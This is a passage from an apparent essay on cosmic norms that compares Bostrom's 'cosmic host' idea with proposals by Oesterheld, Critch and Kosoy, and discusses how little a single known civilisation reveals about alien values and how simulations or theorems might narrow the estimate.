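Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, asks about the preferences of the most powerful agents rather than the most typical ones. His *cosmic host* is the agent or agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because any one of several hypotheses, such as an infinite universe, would be enough.

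The members of a host might share norms for two reasons. Their values might converge as they mature, for instance because advanced societies that can redesign themselves are drawn towards the same values. Or members with different values might reach agreements, through contact or by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom presents both as possibilities without assigning probabilities.

He admits that without a message from the host, our only evidence of its moral views may be our own thinking about morality. He suggests imagining how a question would look to observers who evolved differently, and keeping resources in reserve until we know more. He also expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at discovering cosmic norms. This assumes the available evidence contains an answer. A superintelligence would reason better from the evidence and could run more simulations, but unless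 it found other civilisations, it would still have observed only one civilisation.

Bostrom also points out that cosmic norms might not reflect an average of the members' preferences. They might give one vote to each civilisation, for example, or one to each joule of energy. If expanding civilisations eventually hold trillions of stars each, as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the second rule would give each of them trillions of times the influence of a civilisation that stays at its home star.

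### One observed case

All four proposals have to generalise from a single known civilisation. Suppose an observer starts out considering every possible share of civilisations that care about fairness, from none to all, equally likely. Learning that humans care about it raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3, but the 95% range still runs from 16% to 99%. Studying more human societies hardly helps, because they all share one evolutionary history.

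Even that calculation treats humanity as a random draw. Any civilisation that wonders about alien values must be curious, so we would find curiosity in ourselves even if it were rare elsewhere. Bostrom warns that civilisations like ours might also be atypical in the values they pass on to their machines.

The proposals differ in what they take from Earth, whom they count and what they assume about laws.

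| Proposal | What it takes from Earth | Whom it counts | Laws it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacosmology | Theories of life and goals that scientists have tested only here | Not settled | Simple laws, weighted by length |
| Oesterheld | Most of the specific values | Agents who reason as we do and care about distant places | Any that give a very large universe |
| Critch | The idea of separate agents with boundaries | Civilisations that survive and grow, with larger ones counting for more | Any under which cooperation helps survival |
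| Bostrom | Our own moral thinking, used as evidence | Whoever is powerful enough to shape cosmic norms | Any, including supernatural ones |

Even in Critch's opening example, the answer can depend on whom we count. A reader who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. When this reader asked Google's Gemini the question, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

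Critch suggests a way to make the choice less arbitrary. The observer starts with any population of minds, asks which population each of them would consider representative, averages their answers, and repeats the process with the result. Suppose there are two kinds of mind. The first thinks a representative population is 90% its own kind, and the second thinks it is 80% its own. Repeated averaging settles at two thirds of the first kind and one third of the second, whatever mixture the observer began with. But if each kind thinks a representative population contains only its own kind, the mixture stays at the observer's first guess. To know which case applies, the observer has to know what alien minds think, which the method was supposed to help discover.

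### Narrowing the distribution

Finding a second civilisation that evolved independently and also cared about fairness would raise the bottom of the 95% range for the share of civilisations that do so only from 16% to 29%. Simulations could supply many more cases. Researchers could draw thousands of simple sets of laws at random, run each for as long as is practical, and look for things that copy themselves with variation. They could then search among these for agents that change their behaviour when the consequences of their actions change, and study what those agents pursue. If none of 300 independently evolved populations cared for relatives, the true share of populations that do so among such worlds would probably be below 1%.

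Repeating the study with laws drawn from several programming languages would show how much the result depends on the language. But computers can run only small, fast worlds. Intelligence on Earth took billions of years to evolve, so the sample would leave out most worlds like ours.

Kosoy has imagined a more indirect test. Suppose metacosmology could predict which civilisations run simulations and what physical laws they choose for those simulations. If these predictions explained the exact values of some of our physical constants, and nothing else did, physicists would have evidence for a theory about the motives of beings they had never observed.

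Theorems could cover worlds that are too slow to simulate. Hamilton's rule, for example, doesn't depend on which chemicals carry a creature's genes. The most useful result would be a proof that some value becomes equally common under every set of laws that produces civilisations. The term $p(v \mid L)$ in the formula for $P(v)$ would then be the same for all those sets of laws, so the programming language and the method of counting would no longer matter. Critch's argument about stealing is an informal step towards such a result, but it concerns a norm that creatures with very different final goals could all accept.
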